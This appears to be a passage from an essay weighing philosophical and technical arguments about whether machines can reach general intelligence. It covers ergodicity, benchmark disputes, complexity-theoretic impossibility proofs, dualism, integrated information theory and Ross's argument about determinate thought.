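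Some people who stress the importance of the body are also considering minds without one. New Scientist reports that Tom Froese, a cognitive scientist who has long defended embodiment, now takes disembodied minds seriously. In Closer to Truth's *Shanahan's Embodied Insights from Disembodied Minds*, Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics, holds that biological consciousness is inseparable from embodiment but asks whether the idea of a mind without a body is coherent.

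### Which tasks will machines fail?

The critics name few tasks that they think machines will never do. Jaeger includes "autonomously defining and adjusting goals" in his definition of general intelligence. Since he also holds that algorithms cannot have goals of their own, his conclusion that they won't achieve AGI follows partly from the definition. A definition based on performance could omit this requirement. An accountant is no less intelligent because her employer decides which accounts she works on. Jaeger grants that algorithms may outdo people at specific cognitive tasks.

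Roli and colleagues come closer to a test with a number riddle that has no simple algebraic answer. The solution is to count the closed loops in the digits, so an 8 counts as two. Similar puzzles circulate online, so a language model that solved one might only be reproducing a memorized answer, but researchers could test it on newly invented ones. Roli and colleagues also say that mathematical insight is not algorithmic. If they mean that computers cannot do original mathematics, the verified proof of Erdős's problem 728 is evidence against that claim.

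Roli and colleagues make a firmer prediction about artificial life, the attempt to evolve lifelike creatures in software. They say that such simulations always get stuck at some level of complexity and will never produce anything truly new. In a program called Avida, digital organisms reproduce and mutate, and can become predators or parasites, but Roli and colleagues count even these outcomes as possibilities implicit in the original set-up. If they can say this about any surprise after it has happened, no result could show them to be wrong.

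They recognise part of this difficulty, writing that their argument "may be of no practical importance" if nobody can distinguish a sophisticated imitation of agency from the real thing by observation. They reply that their account explains more about living things, including how organisms maintain and repair themselves. This gives biologists a good reason to take the account seriously, but it doesn't help forecasters predict which jobs machines will be able to do.

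Jaeger's one forecast about AGI is that, if anyone ever creates it, it will come from a biological laboratory. If AGI is defined by performance, a conventional computer that did the full range of human cognitive work would refute this forecast, though Jaeger could still call the result mimicry.

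## Could machine intelligence be possible in principle and still out of reach?

Step 4 of the argument is that people have, or could get, the knowledge, energy and time to build a machine that does what a brain does. A materialist can accept every earlier step and still reject this one, because AGI might be physically possible but not feasible, like the complete table of chess moves. Critics have argued separately that people cannot get the necessary knowledge, that the machine would need too much energy, and that no machine could learn human behaviour in a realistic time.

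### Systems that nobody can model

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, call their position a version of "strict materialism" and deny ever suggesting that intelligence involves anything non-physical. They still hold that AGI is impossible. A computer can only run a mathematical model, and they argue that nobody can produce an adequate model of a human being, however fast computers become.

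They distinguish systems that explicit equations can capture from complex systems, which evolve, exchange energy with their surroundings and behave differently in different contexts. They count people and their environments as complex, and say that mathematics can describe such systems only partially and for limited purposes. Modelling part of a brain would not be enough, because even a partial malfunction, such as intoxication, disrupts how the brain works.

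The formal part of their argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at a great many cases at once. Rolling one die a million times gives an average of about 3.5, and so does rolling a million dice once. If *X(t)* is the quantity at time *t* and E[*X*] is its average over all cases, ergodicity requires that, as *T* grows without limit,

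(1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ *X(t)* d*t* → E[*X*].

Landgrebe and Smith borrow a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters to show how this can fail. In each round, a fair coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so wealth averaged over all possible players grows by 5 per cent a round. But a player who wins and loses equally often multiplies her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds, or by √0.9 ≈ 0.95 per round. If everyone starts with £100 and plays 100 rounds, the expected wealth is more than £13,000, but a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has about 52 pence. Roughly 86 players in 100 lose money, and a few enormous fortunes pull up the average.

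A machine-learning program adjusts itself until its average error on past examples is small. That average reliably predicts later performance only if the later examples come from the same distribution, meaning that the same kinds of cases occur with the same frequencies. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition. For instance, a program that learned to plan business travel from 2019 records would have had no examples like the spring of 2020.

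But the gamble is easy to model, even though it is non-ergodic. A player's wealth eventually reaches values never seen in earlier rounds, yet a program that had learned the two multipliers and the odds from those rounds would still describe every later round correctly. Learning fails when the rules keep changing and no stable pattern governs the changes. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that real complex systems are much less regular than the gamble. But non-ergodicity alone doesn't show that human life has too little regularity to learn from. They need a separate argument for that, since grammar and arithmetic, at least, change slowly or not at all.

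### What a simulated brain would need

Some defenders of AGI appeal to a theorem that a neural network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like over a bounded range of inputs. If intelligent behaviour is such a function, from situations to responses, then some network can approximate it. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem doesn't show that training would ever find that network, and that it assumes a fixed function, which they think intelligent behaviour is not. They are clearly right about training, because the theorem establishes only that the network exists.

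Other defenders appeal to Deutsch's principle, which implies that a universal computer could simulate a brain. Landgrebe and Smith have three objections:

1. The principle is a conjecture about physics, and nobody has proved it.
2. A simulation needs the brain's equations and starting state. That would mean describing about 10²⁶ interacting particles, together with the surroundings that affect them, and nobody could obtain this information.
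3. Even an exact simulation would reproduce only one course of events in one brain. It would not predict the open environment in which the brain has to act.

Landgrebe and Smith are right that the principle is unproven, though it would only have to hold for brains. Their objection about missing information bears most on step 4. They accept that a computer could calculate a complex system's behaviour if someone supplied the right model, so their claim is that AGI is infeasible, rather than that brains do something uncomputable. Their figure makes it hard to believe that anyone will copy a brain particle by particle. It is a much weaker objection to a project that never measures a brain, or to a simulation that leaves out most of the particles.

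The objection about the environment seems mistaken. A person is also only one course of events in one brain, and cannot predict an open environment either. If a simulated engineer reacted to a cracked bridge as a real engineer would, she would be just as useful, even though neither had foreseen the crack.

### Does a machine need a complete model?

Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. Brains therefore cope with a world that nobody can fully model. A materialist must suppose that some physical mechanism allows them to do this, and can ask why engineers could not build another mechanism that does it too. Landgrebe and Smith would answer that a computer, unlike a brain, can act only through a mathematical model. But that model need not fully describe either the world or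 the brain, just as a thermostat can keep a room warm without any model of the weather.

Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, develops this reply against the first edition of Landgrebe and Smith's book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, argues that they demand a perfect emulation of human intelligence when an imperfect one might do. Landgrebe and Smith say that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that only mathematical proof can provide. Rapaport replies that human drivers don't have it, and that what matters is whether the cars cause fewer serious accidents overall, even if some of their accidents are of kinds that people never have.

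Rapaport also believes that thinking depends partly on leaving out detail. A hot-air balloonist who tried to follow every atom of gas would have far more information than she needed and would fly worse because of it. Like Turing, he requires only that a machine come within the range of human ability, not that it match any particular brain.

Rapaport's other main criticism is that Landgrebe and Smith do not justify the word "impossible". They compare modelling complex systems to solving the halting problem, which is provably impossible, but they offer no proof of their own. Rapaport says their evidence shows only that nobody currently knows how to model such systems (an "epistemic" cannot), yet they use it to assert that no method could ever exist (a "logical" cannot). On whether new mathematics could help, they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out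 the necessary revolution. Rapaport replies that people before Newton and Leibniz could not have imagined calculus either.

This criticism is sound, but it matters less for step 4 than Rapaport suggests. Something can be out of reach without being logically impossible, and a long record of failure to model complex systems would be a good reason to expect more failure. That record would support a low probability of machine intelligence in the coming decades, but not the conclusion that it will never be achieved.

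Language models have already cast doubt on one claim in the book. Rapaport quotes Landgrebe and Smith as saying that it is impossible "to even begin to collect" enough data to train a network to respond appropriately in any given conversation. Language models now converse well enough that interrogators often take them for people. Jones and Bergen's conversations lasted fifteen minutes at most, so this does not show that a model could respond appropriately in every conversation, but enough data for ordinary conversation was evidently available.

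Landgrebe and Smith can still reasonably reply to Rapaport that an imperfect model may fail badly, rather than slightly, when circumstances change. For example, a car that drives itself perfectly in Arizona might be useless in snow. Researchers can test whether learned systems fail in this way.

### The dispute over software tests

Landgrebe and Smith think recent tests support them. Their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real programming problems from the code-sharing site GitHub. A model has to repair software, and the software's own tests determine whether the repair works. Companies often reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a smaller, human-checked set, and the best models solved nearly 80 per cent of it.

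In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting these scores. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed to solve, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Some tests rejected solutions that worked. The staff also found that models from several companies could reproduce some official solutions from memory, which strongly suggests the models had seen them in training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026).

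Landgrebe and Smith are therefore right that a high score on this benchmark is weak evidence of general ability. But OpenAI's 59.4 per cent figure applies only to 138 problems, which were 27.6 per cent of the set and were chosen because models struggled with them. The 82 or so flawed ones make up about 16 per cent of all 500, so OpenAI did not find that most of the benchmark was faulty. Memorised answers also raise a model's score, while tests that reject working solutions lower it. The benchmark may have overstated what models could do, as Landgrebe and Smith say, but the 59.4 per cent figure does not establish this.

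Landgrebe and Smith also cite SWE-bench Pro, a newer test whose designers tried to limit memorisation. Leading models solved about 23 per cent of it when it came out in 2025, whereas comparable models scored over 70 per cent on the older test. They acknowledge that the new problems were deliberately longer and harder, so memorisation explains only part of the gap. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5.2 had solved more than half of the public problems in SWE-bench Pro. Some of the improvement may have come from differences in how OpenAI ran the test, and public problems can leak into training data. But if the low scores had reflected a permanent inability to handle unfamiliar code, they should not have risen so soon.

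Landgrebe and Smith write that language models have very high error rates in practical software work and that the code they generate often causes outages. They add in a footnote that the models are "very effective and efficient" for programmers who carefully review the results. A tool that needs careful review is not AGI, but it can cope with at least some new situations, since every commercial program differs from the ones before it.

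Landgrebe and Smith predict that tests with constantly renewed, unseen problems will show that machines cannot become intelligent. Early results on one test of unfamiliar puzzles, ARC-AGI-3, go against this prediction. The ARC Prize Foundation reported that the best score under its standard conditions rose from under 1 per cent in March 2026 to 62.7 per cent in September. Landgrebe and Smith also say that a faulty test cannot prove that a capability is absent, and that their claim of impossibility has to rest on the argument about complex systems.

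### The price of using a different material

The philosopher Zoe Drayson argues that computation is "medium independent", or not tied to any particular material, because a computation is an abstract pattern and not a physical thing. Mazviita Chirimuuta replies in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026) that this does not settle whether anyone would have the resources to build a version in another material. If running a brain's computation in silicon took a data centre the size of Asia, medium independence would be of little use.

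She therefore defines *practical* medium independence. What a system can do is practically medium independent if there is a formal description of the system that meets two conditions:

1. People could feasibly implement the description in a fundamentally different material, using a reasonable estimate of the resources available to them.
2. The description is rich enough to account for everything that researchers have found the system can do.

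Morse code easily meets the definition. Flashes, sounds and pencil marks all work, because only the difference between long and short signals matters. In Chirimuuta's view, ordinary digital computers also meet it, because engineers could build them from other materials, though perhaps less efficiently. A quantum computer probably does not, since ordinary hardware could not match its speed. For the brain, she restricts the definition to cognitive abilities, so a machine would not have to maintain cell membranes.

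She thinks the brain fails because meeting one of the two conditions makes it harder to meet the other. Today's artificial neural networks are feasible to run, but they represent the brain's electrical signals only roughly and leave out its chemistry, so they do not reproduce everything that brains do. For example, they learn at very different rates from animals. A description that included every relevant molecule might account for all the brain's abilities, but simulating those molecules takes too much computing to be feasible for a whole brain.

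Chirimuuta thinks the molecules matter because of how brains evolved. Neurons take a lot of energy to build and maintain, and the brain uses about 20 per cent of a resting body's energy. Evolution therefore favoured brains that processed a lot of information with little energy. She argues that, to do this, brains had to exploit as many physical properties of living cells as possible.

She illustrates the point with a person signalling with one arm. If only "up" and "down" count, each position carries one bit of information. If an observer can tell eight angles apart, each position carries three bits for little extra effort. But the richer code depends on how arms move, and would be hard to transfer to a lamp that is only on or off. In the same way, a brain that uses every property of its cells needs little energy to run but is very hard to copy in any other material. She says evolution "could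 not afford to be so wasteful" as to build a brain from material whose fine details did not matter.

Chirimuuta's evolutionary argument explains well why brains are efficient, but it does not establish how many of their biological details matter to thinking. Evolution has to work with the cells it already has, and some of their chemistry may simply keep them alive. Chirimuuta argues that no clear line divides a neuron's metabolism from its information processing. But she also says it is an open question how much detail a good model can omit, and she cites a very simplified model of part of the visual cortex that did surprisingly well against a more detailed one. Her argument makes it more likely that the details matter, but finding out how many do will take experiments.

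Even if she is right about the brain, her conclusion is about how a machine works and what it experiences, not how well it performs. By "human-like AGI" she means a machine that has all our abilities, including consciousness and understanding, and gets them by approximating the brain's methods. She concludes that this is not feasible on digital hardware and would probably require living tissue. But she explicitly allows that artificial networks may have "an alien form of information processing" that we might want to call intelligence.

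Efficiency could still limit performance indirectly, because a capable machine that costs too much to run will not replace anyone. The figures Chirimuuta cites put the brain at about 17 watts and a large computing cluster at about 2 million watts. If one artificial lawyer needed the whole cluster, its electricity would cost $200 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, which some clients already pay for a human lawyer. If it needed a thousand such clusters, the electricity would cost $200,000 an hour, and nobody would hire it. This kind of calculation could turn Chirimuuta's argument into a forecast, but she does not attempt the calculation. She leaves for later work the question of whether simulating the relevant chemistry would merely exceed today's energy supply or would need resources on a cosmic scale.

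### Learning to behave like a person

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists, go further in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claiming a mathematical proof that AGI is out of practical reach. They accept for the sake of argument that human thinking is a form of computation, then ask whether an engineer could create a human-like program by training it on records of human behaviour.

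They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, with every advantage. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution *D*, each of which pairs a situation with something a person did in it. Her data contain no errors. She can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has yet invented, and a suitable program is guaranteed to exist. Her task is to find a program *A*, no larger than some fixed size, that satisfies

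Pr[*A(s)* is a human-like response to *s*] ≥ chance + *ε(n)*.

Here *s* is a situation drawn from *D*, *n* is the amount of information needed to describe a situation, and *ε(n)* is a small margin that must not shrink too fast as *n* grows. If 4 of 16 possible responses are human-like, random choice succeeds 25 per cent of the time, and the program only has to do slightly better. Dr Ingenia doesn't always have to succeed, as long as her chance of success is not negligible.

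Their "Ingenia Theorem" is that this task is intractable. No method can complete it in a time that grows reasonably with *n*, unless a widely held belief in computer science is wrong. Dr Ingenia might manage very simple situations, but the time and data she needed would quickly become astronomical in more complicated ones.

The proof uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives samples that each pair a string of binary digits with a single digit, 0 or 1. She also knows that one of two things is true. Either a small, fast program can predict the single digit perfectly, or no small program can do noticeably better than guessing. She has to work out which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is intractable. The proof then runs as follows:

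1. Suppose that some fast method *M* could do Dr Ingenia's task.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance and give its samples to *M* as if they were records of human behaviour.
3. Run *M* several times, test each resulting program on new samples, and keep the best one.
4. If that program does noticeably better than chance, a perfect program must exist. If it does not, there is very probably no such program.
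5. *M* would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so there is no such method.

van Rooij and colleagues conclude that claims about the inevitable arrival of AGI are false, and that any system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy". They expect such systems to look human in easy tests and to fail in rigorous ones.

### The missing structure

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy objects to step 2 of the proof. He points out that *D* starts out as the distribution of human behaviour, but the proof requires a method that works on any distribution a computer can sample efficiently. A method might learn how people behave and still fail on the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which have nothing to do with people. The proof therefore establishes only that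 no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew.

Human behaviour is far from arbitrary, and a learning method can use its patterns. Chess players almost always make legal moves, for example, and people writing English mostly follow its grammar. The existence of some unlearnable distributions does not show that human behaviour is unlearnable, just as the fact that very large sudokus can be intractable does not show that an ordinary sudoku is.

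Guerzhoy also argues that the proof, if valid, would rule out tasks that machines can already learn. Its mathematics is not specific to people, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "the labels on photographs in ImageNet", a large collection of images, and conclude that no machine could learn to recognise the photographs, though AlexNet did so in 2012. The proof would even rule out the trivial task of learning to separate dark images from bright ones.

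Learning is possible only if *D* has some structure. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) gives the general result, known as "no free lunch", that all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible pattern. For example, half of all sequences of 0s and 1s that begin 1, 1, 1, 1 continue with 0, so predicting another 1 is no better than guessing if every sequence is equally likely. People and machines do better because some patterns are more likely than others in the real world, and because they start with expectations that suit it. No learner, human or machine, is general in the sense of being good at every possible task.

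Children are a further reason to doubt that human behaviour is unlearnable, since they learn to behave like the people around them within a couple of decades. If thinking is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, a child's brain carries out a learning method that works on human behaviour, and Dr Ingenia may use any method. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that children inherit brains whose starting organisation nobody knows how to write down. That is a good reason to think Dr Ingenia's task is hard, but it concerns the limits of present knowledge, which their theorem doesn't address.

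A defender could try to repair the proof by arguing that some human behaviour is unlearnable. People can carry out almost any calculation with pencil and paper, including encrypting a message with a secret key, and no program could learn to predict the encrypted text from examples. Guerzhoy replies that this failure would not be interesting, since another person without the key could not predict the text either. If the records included the key and the intermediate steps, predicting the text might become easy. A successful repair would need an exact definition of "human-like" and a proof that behaviour fitting that definition is intractable to learn. Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, and he agrees that nobody has proved that AGI is inevitable.

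Even a repaired proof would not rule out AGI defined by performance. Dr Ingenia has to produce responses that a person might give, but such an AGI only has to do the work at least as well as a person, as Stockfish does at chess without imitating anyone.

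## Can someone who rejects materialism expect machine intelligence?

Landgrebe and Smith are materialists who think that AGI is impossible. The philosopher David Chalmers rejects materialism in favor of property dualism, and he thinks that people will probably build machines as intelligent as themselves.

Chalmers's best-known argument for dualism concerns zombies, imaginary creatures that are exact physical copies of people but have no experience. He doesn't believe that zombies exist, but he argues that the idea of one contains no contradiction, so the physical facts about a person cannot by themselves guarantee that the person feels anything. Many materialists reply that we can imagine things that aren't possible.

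The zombie thought experiment does not support the view that dualism rules out AGI. Chalmers describes a zombie as a being without experience that talks, works and passes exams exactly as its human twin does, because the same neurons send the same signals to the same muscles. It would even write the same books about consciousness. A machine that did all this without experience would be no stranger than the zombie.

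Chalmers also thinks that a machine with the right functional organisation would have a mind. He believes that laws of nature connect experience to organisation, just as they make masses attract each other, though logic requires neither. His argument about replacing neurons one at a time is meant to support this.

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) measures intelligence entirely by behaviour, so his forecast does not depend on his theory of consciousness. He argues that the brain is a machine whose parts interact according to laws, that people will be able to emulate it, and that the emulation would have human-level intelligence. He concludes that such intelligence will arrive within centuries unless a disaster or a deliberate choice prevents it. He put the chance of its arriving before 2100 at over one half, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. His main reason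 for caution, that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, has nothing to do with dualism. According to *AI and Consciousness*, he made a separate estimate for consciousness in 2023, arguing for about 25 per cent confidence that AI would be conscious within a decade.

### If every movement has a physical cause

A dualist can expect AGI because of causal closure, the principle that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause if it has a cause at all. The qualification allows for chance events, such as radioactive decay. Suppose someone touches a hot pan and says "ouch". The heat sets off nerve signals that travel to her brain, which makes the muscles of her throat and tongue contract. If closure is true, no step in this process needs a nonphysical cause.

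The argument from closure to machine performance has four steps:

1. Apart from chance, every human movement and word has a sufficient physical cause.
2. People do cognitive work, such as proving a theorem or diagnosing an illness, for others to use only by moving, speaking or writing.
3. Physical processes are therefore enough to produce that work.
4. A machine that reproduced the relevant effects of those processes would do the work equally well, whatever consciousness is.

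Closure gives a forecaster all she needs from step 1 of the longer argument, the claim that physical processes carry out human cognition. It does not show that a computer could reproduce those processes, so Penrose can accept closure and still deny that an ordinary computer could achieve AGI.

Philosophers more often use closure to argue for materialism. If the woman's pain made her say "ouch", and a physical cause was enough to make her say it, then the pain was either that physical cause or an unneeded second one. A dualist who accepts closure has to believe in such redundant causes or deny that pain causes anything.

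The evidence for closure is strong but indirect. Physiologists have explained a great deal about how nerve cells work without finding anything that needs a nonphysical cause, but nobody has traced every cause in a working human brain. Chalmers thinks the evidence favours a mechanical brain but does not consider the matter entirely settled.

### Epiphenomenalism, panpsychism and idealism

Epiphenomenalists believe that experience causes nothing. In 1874 the English biologist T. H. Huxley compared consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which the engine powers but does nothing to move the train. On this view no task can require experience, though a task might still require the brain process that produces it. In that case a capable machine might be conscious as a by-product.

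Epiphenomenalism implies, strangely, that people's pain plays no part in making them complain of it. Many philosophers reject it for that reason. But anyone who accepts it cannot consistently claim that machines will fail because they lack feeling.

Panpsychists can give experience a larger role without changing what anyone should expect machines to do. Some of them argue that physics describes how an electron behaves but not what it is in itself, and suggest that its inner nature is a very simple form of experience. On this view, experience plays a part in one electron repelling another, but electrons, including those in a computer chip, still move exactly as the equations of physics predict. Panpsychists disagree about how the tiny experiences in a brain combine into one mind and whether those in a chip could do so, but the answers don't affect the chip's output. Only a panpsychist who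 thought that matter in the brain broke the usual equations would have a reason to expect a difference in performance.

For an idealist, even a computer chip is mental. Bernardo Kastrup, a philosopher and computer engineer, holds that there is one universal consciousness, that each living thing is a part of it that has become cut off from the rest, and that a brain is what such a part looks like from outside. He denies that computers have inner lives of their own, and compares the case to a simulated kidney, which produces no urine. Kary and Mahner made the same point about a simulated stomach. Yet idealists, like materialists, have to explain why the world follows regular laws. If "matter" is the appearance of mental activity, and the appearances obey the laws of physics, an engineer can rely on those laws to build a machine. Kastrup's kidney comparison is about whether the machine has experience.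 It doesn't rule out intelligent work, since a contract drafted by the machine would be a real contract.

### A theory that separates intelligence from experience

Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, separates consciousness from intelligence most sharply. It is a scientific theory, not a position on materialism, but it begins with experience instead of matter. In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch (2014) start from five axioms about experience, one of which is that every experience is integrated. From these they derive what a physical system must be like to be conscious and a measure of how conscious it is, Φ (phi), which depends on how much the system does as a whole beyond what its parts do separately.

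Integrated information theory gives a little consciousness to some very simple systems, as panpsychists do. But Tononi and Koch write that digital computers "would experience next to nothing", even if they behaved like us or ran a faithful simulation of a human brain. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes the example they use to explain this. In a small network whose parts affect one another, Φ, the theory's measure of integrated information, is above zero. A larger network gives the same outputs but passes signals in only one direction. As a whole it generates no more information than its parts do, so its Φ is zero.

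Ordinary computers pass signals in more than one direction, but *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that they would still score badly, because a computer probably breaks down into many small parts with little causal structure, whatever software it runs. Under the theory, however, a silicon brain whose parts were physically connected much as neurons are would be conscious in the same sense as we are.

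Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, analysed a basic computer that simulates another simple system. The two were functionally equivalent, but according to the theory their experience differed, whatever the simulated system did. They conclude that a computer might reproduce all our behaviour, possibly by simulating our neurons, without reproducing our experience. They also write that recent progress suggests AGI "is within reach". They deny that a digital AGI would share our experience, but they do not doubt that engineers could build one.

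Critics of the theory object that no experiment on behaviour could confirm it, since two systems with the same outputs would give the same reports about their experience. That is a serious problem for a theory of consciousness but not for a forecaster, who may care more that the one-directional network needed extra parts. If integrated systems can do the same work with less material, evolution might have favoured conscious brains for that reason, while engineers with large budgets could afford the extra parts.

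### A soul that moves the body

Chalmers regards interactionism, a kind of dualism, as the most important remaining objection to the claim that the brain is a machine. Interactionists believe that the mind is nonphysical and affects what the body does, so they deny causal closure. Descartes was an interactionist, and in 1643 Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked him how an immaterial soul could move a body. Interactionists still have no agreed answer. In the twentieth century, the neuroscientist John Eccles suggested that the mind changes the probability that nerve cells will release their chemical messengers.

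Interactionism could be tested in principle. If Eccles was right, a brain making a decision should release neurotransmitters at rates different from those expected from physics alone. A computer model of every physical detail of a person's brain should also behave differently from the person. Nobody can yet build such a model, and no experiment has established that the release rates differ from those expected from physics.

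Even if the prediction came true, it would not follow that AGI is impossible. Chalmers points out that engineers might be able to emulate the nonphysical process or create one artificially, though he thinks neither is obvious. Turing raised a version of the second possibility when he replied to the theological objection that God could give a soul to a machine. A finite table could also, in principle, hold a lifetime of anyone's responses, whether or not that person has a soul, which limits how much a soul can add to performance. An interactionist who wants to rule out AGI must therefore argue that no program of practical size could give the same responses.

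To make that argument, an interactionist would need to say which abilities the soul provides. Descartes named two, fitting conversation and general competence, and machines now manage the first. A modern interactionist who names no ability makes no claim that forecasters can check. She can reasonably put a lower probability on AGI than a materialist would, but she cannot infer from her view which jobs machines will remain unable to do.

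### Ross's adding machine

The American philosopher James Ross tried to show that part of human thinking itself is immaterial. Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, argued as follows:

1. Some human thinking, such as adding, is determinate, meaning that it has one definite form and excludes every incompatible form.
2. No physical process is determinate in this way.
3. Such thinking is therefore not wholly a physical process.

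His second premise comes from an example by the philosopher Saul Kripke. Define an operation called "quaddition", with the symbol ⊕, by the rule

*x* ⊕ *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Adding 68 and 57 gives 125, but quadding them gives 5. If a calculator has only been given numbers below 57, its results fit both operations. Entering 68 and 57 would show which one it performs, so Ross moves the point where the two diverge beyond anything the machine will ever calculate. If a calculator accepts numbers of up to eight digits, and quaddition differs from addition only for numbers above 10⁴⁰, everything the calculator ever does will be consistent with both.

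Feser (2013), in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, presents Kripke's argument that we can't tell whether a machine is adding or quadding by examining its circuits. If a machine showed 5 for some very large sum, it might be a broken adding machine or a quadding machine that works correctly. To decide which, we would have to know what its designer meant it to do, and the circuits alone do not contain that information. Ross concludes that machines never really add but only simulate addition, "the way puppets walk".

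Ross thinks people are different. When I add 11 and 11, I am doing something that would have given 44 for 22 and 22, and the right answer for every other pair, even though I make mistakes and won't live long enough to add every pair. A critic could say that people only approximate addition too. Ross replies that valid reasoning has to lead from truth to truth in every possible case, so if we only ever approximate it, nobody has ever reasoned validly, including the critic. He also argues that the critic needs a definite idea of addition to deny that we add, and that having this idea is already determinate thinking.

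### Feser's defence and its critics

Edward Feser, a philosopher in the tradition of Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, defends Ross's argument and distinguishes it from Chalmers's. Feser thinks the decisive problem for materialism is reasoning, not the felt quality of experience. In an example he takes from Descartes, we can't form distinct mental pictures of a figure with 1,000 sides and one with 1,002, but we easily understand the difference. He takes this as a sign that concepts are more exact than any image, and he argues that they are also more exact than any pattern in the brain. He accepts that thought normally needs the brain, which is why a brain injury can impair it, but denies that the brain alone is enough.

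Feser answers several objections. Peter Dillard argued that Kripke's example concerns only our evidence, so the machine may be adding even if we can't prove it. Feser replies that, for Kripke, even an all-knowing God could find no fact about a person's past behaviour and sensations that settled whether the person was adding. Dillard also pointed to the logic gates in a computer chip. An "and" gate gives a signal only when both its inputs are on, whereas an "or" gate needs just one, and this looks like a definite physical difference. Feser answers that a supposed "and" gate might be a faulty gate of another kind. Brian Leftow suggested that the brain and its surroundings together might determine what a thought is about. Feser treats the two as one larger machine and raises the same question about it.

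A harder objection is that Kripke's puzzle also applies to minds. If nothing in a person's behaviour, sensations or mental images makes it true that she means addition, it is hard to see how an immaterial state could. Feser replies that a mark on paper could have meant something else, but a concept of addition could not, because it has no nature apart from being about addition. Kripke had called this kind of reply "desperate" because it leaves the state mysterious. Feser prefers accepting a mystery to holding a position he considers self-refuting.

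Ross's first premise is the weaker one. In *Purity of form and function*, Wein (2013) sees no good reason to believe that logical thinking must involve what Ross calls "pure forms", and complains that Ross hardly explains them. Robert Pasnau made a related objection to Aquinas, that a thought need not share the properties of what it is about. A thought about a red car is not red, and someone might likewise think about an exact operation through a brain process that is not perfectly exact. Feser answers that Ross attributes exactness to the thinking itself. But that is the point in dispute. An engineer can calculate well enough to design a bridge that stands even if her thoughts don't settle the result for numbers above 10⁴⁰.

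Whoever is right about this, Ross does not expect the machine to fail. He says that it reliably gets the results we do, "perhaps even more reliably than we do". He comes closest to naming a human advantage in a footnote. He argues that if thoughts were brain states, a brain with 10¹⁴⁰ possible states would leave infinitely many theorems that we could never understand, whereas he believes that we could in principle understand any theorem. But nobody lives long enough to understand more than a limited number of theorems, so this advantage could never show up in anyone's work.

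Ross's followers also have to explain what moves a mathematician's hand when she writes down 125. If her brain activity is a sufficient cause, a machine that reproduced the brain's effects would write 125 too. If it is not, Ross's followers must predict a gap in the physical causes, as interactionists do, and Ross's argument provides no evidence of one. Feser, who dislikes the picture of a soul pushing on a brain, describes the thought and the nerve activity as two aspects of a single event, much as a sentence has both a meaning and a sound. This makes the relation less odd, but it doesn't settle whether the nerve activity is enough to move the hand.

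### The Catholic Church's position

Some of the same ideas appear in *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence that two Vatican departments published in January 2025. It draws on Aquinas to distinguish two sides of human intelligence. Reason works through an argument step by step, and intellect grasps a truth directly. The note says that soul and body form "a single nature", so unlike Descartes, it does not describe a soul lodged inside a machine-like body. It also says that people do not normally know anything without the body, and that no device working only with data could match what they can learn from illness, reconciliation and even a sunset.

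According to the note, "intelligence" means different things when applied to humans and machines. In a machine, it means producing suitable responses by any method. In a human, it belongs to the whole person, including relationships, feelings and openness to truth and goodness. The note therefore says AI has "sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, but not the ability to think". It warns that treating the two as equivalent may lead us to value people for the work they can do.

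The note says little against AGI in the performance sense. It describes AGI as a single system able to perform any task within the scope of human intelligence, and reports that many researchers hope to build one, without calling this impossible. It says that AI already rivals or surpasses people in producing some kinds of text and images. Its clearest limits are that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral judgement or real relationships, which leaves open whether it could later. It is firmer about empathy, saying that no AI application can genuinely experience it, though AI can simulate an empathetic response.

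### From performance to understanding

When a machine succeeds at a task, people who hold these views can say that it still doesn't understand or feel anything. Whether that is an evasion depends on what they said beforehand. Ross could say it consistently because he had already granted that machines get the right results, and the Vatican had likewise separated performing tasks from thinking. But someone who had predicted that machines would never converse because they lack reason would have to admit that conversation was a bad test of reason or that the prediction was wrong.

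A defender might still argue that a lack of understanding will eventually cause errors in a system's performance. For example, a network trained on sums of up to five digits might fail on sums of ten digits, having learned something like quaddition instead of addition. This is a useful warning, but engineers can test for such failures and correct them, and schoolchildren who misunderstand how to carry a digit make similar mistakes. The defender would have to show that some of these failures can't be corrected. Ross's argument doesn't show this, because he accepts that a machine can simulate addition as reliably as anyone could want.

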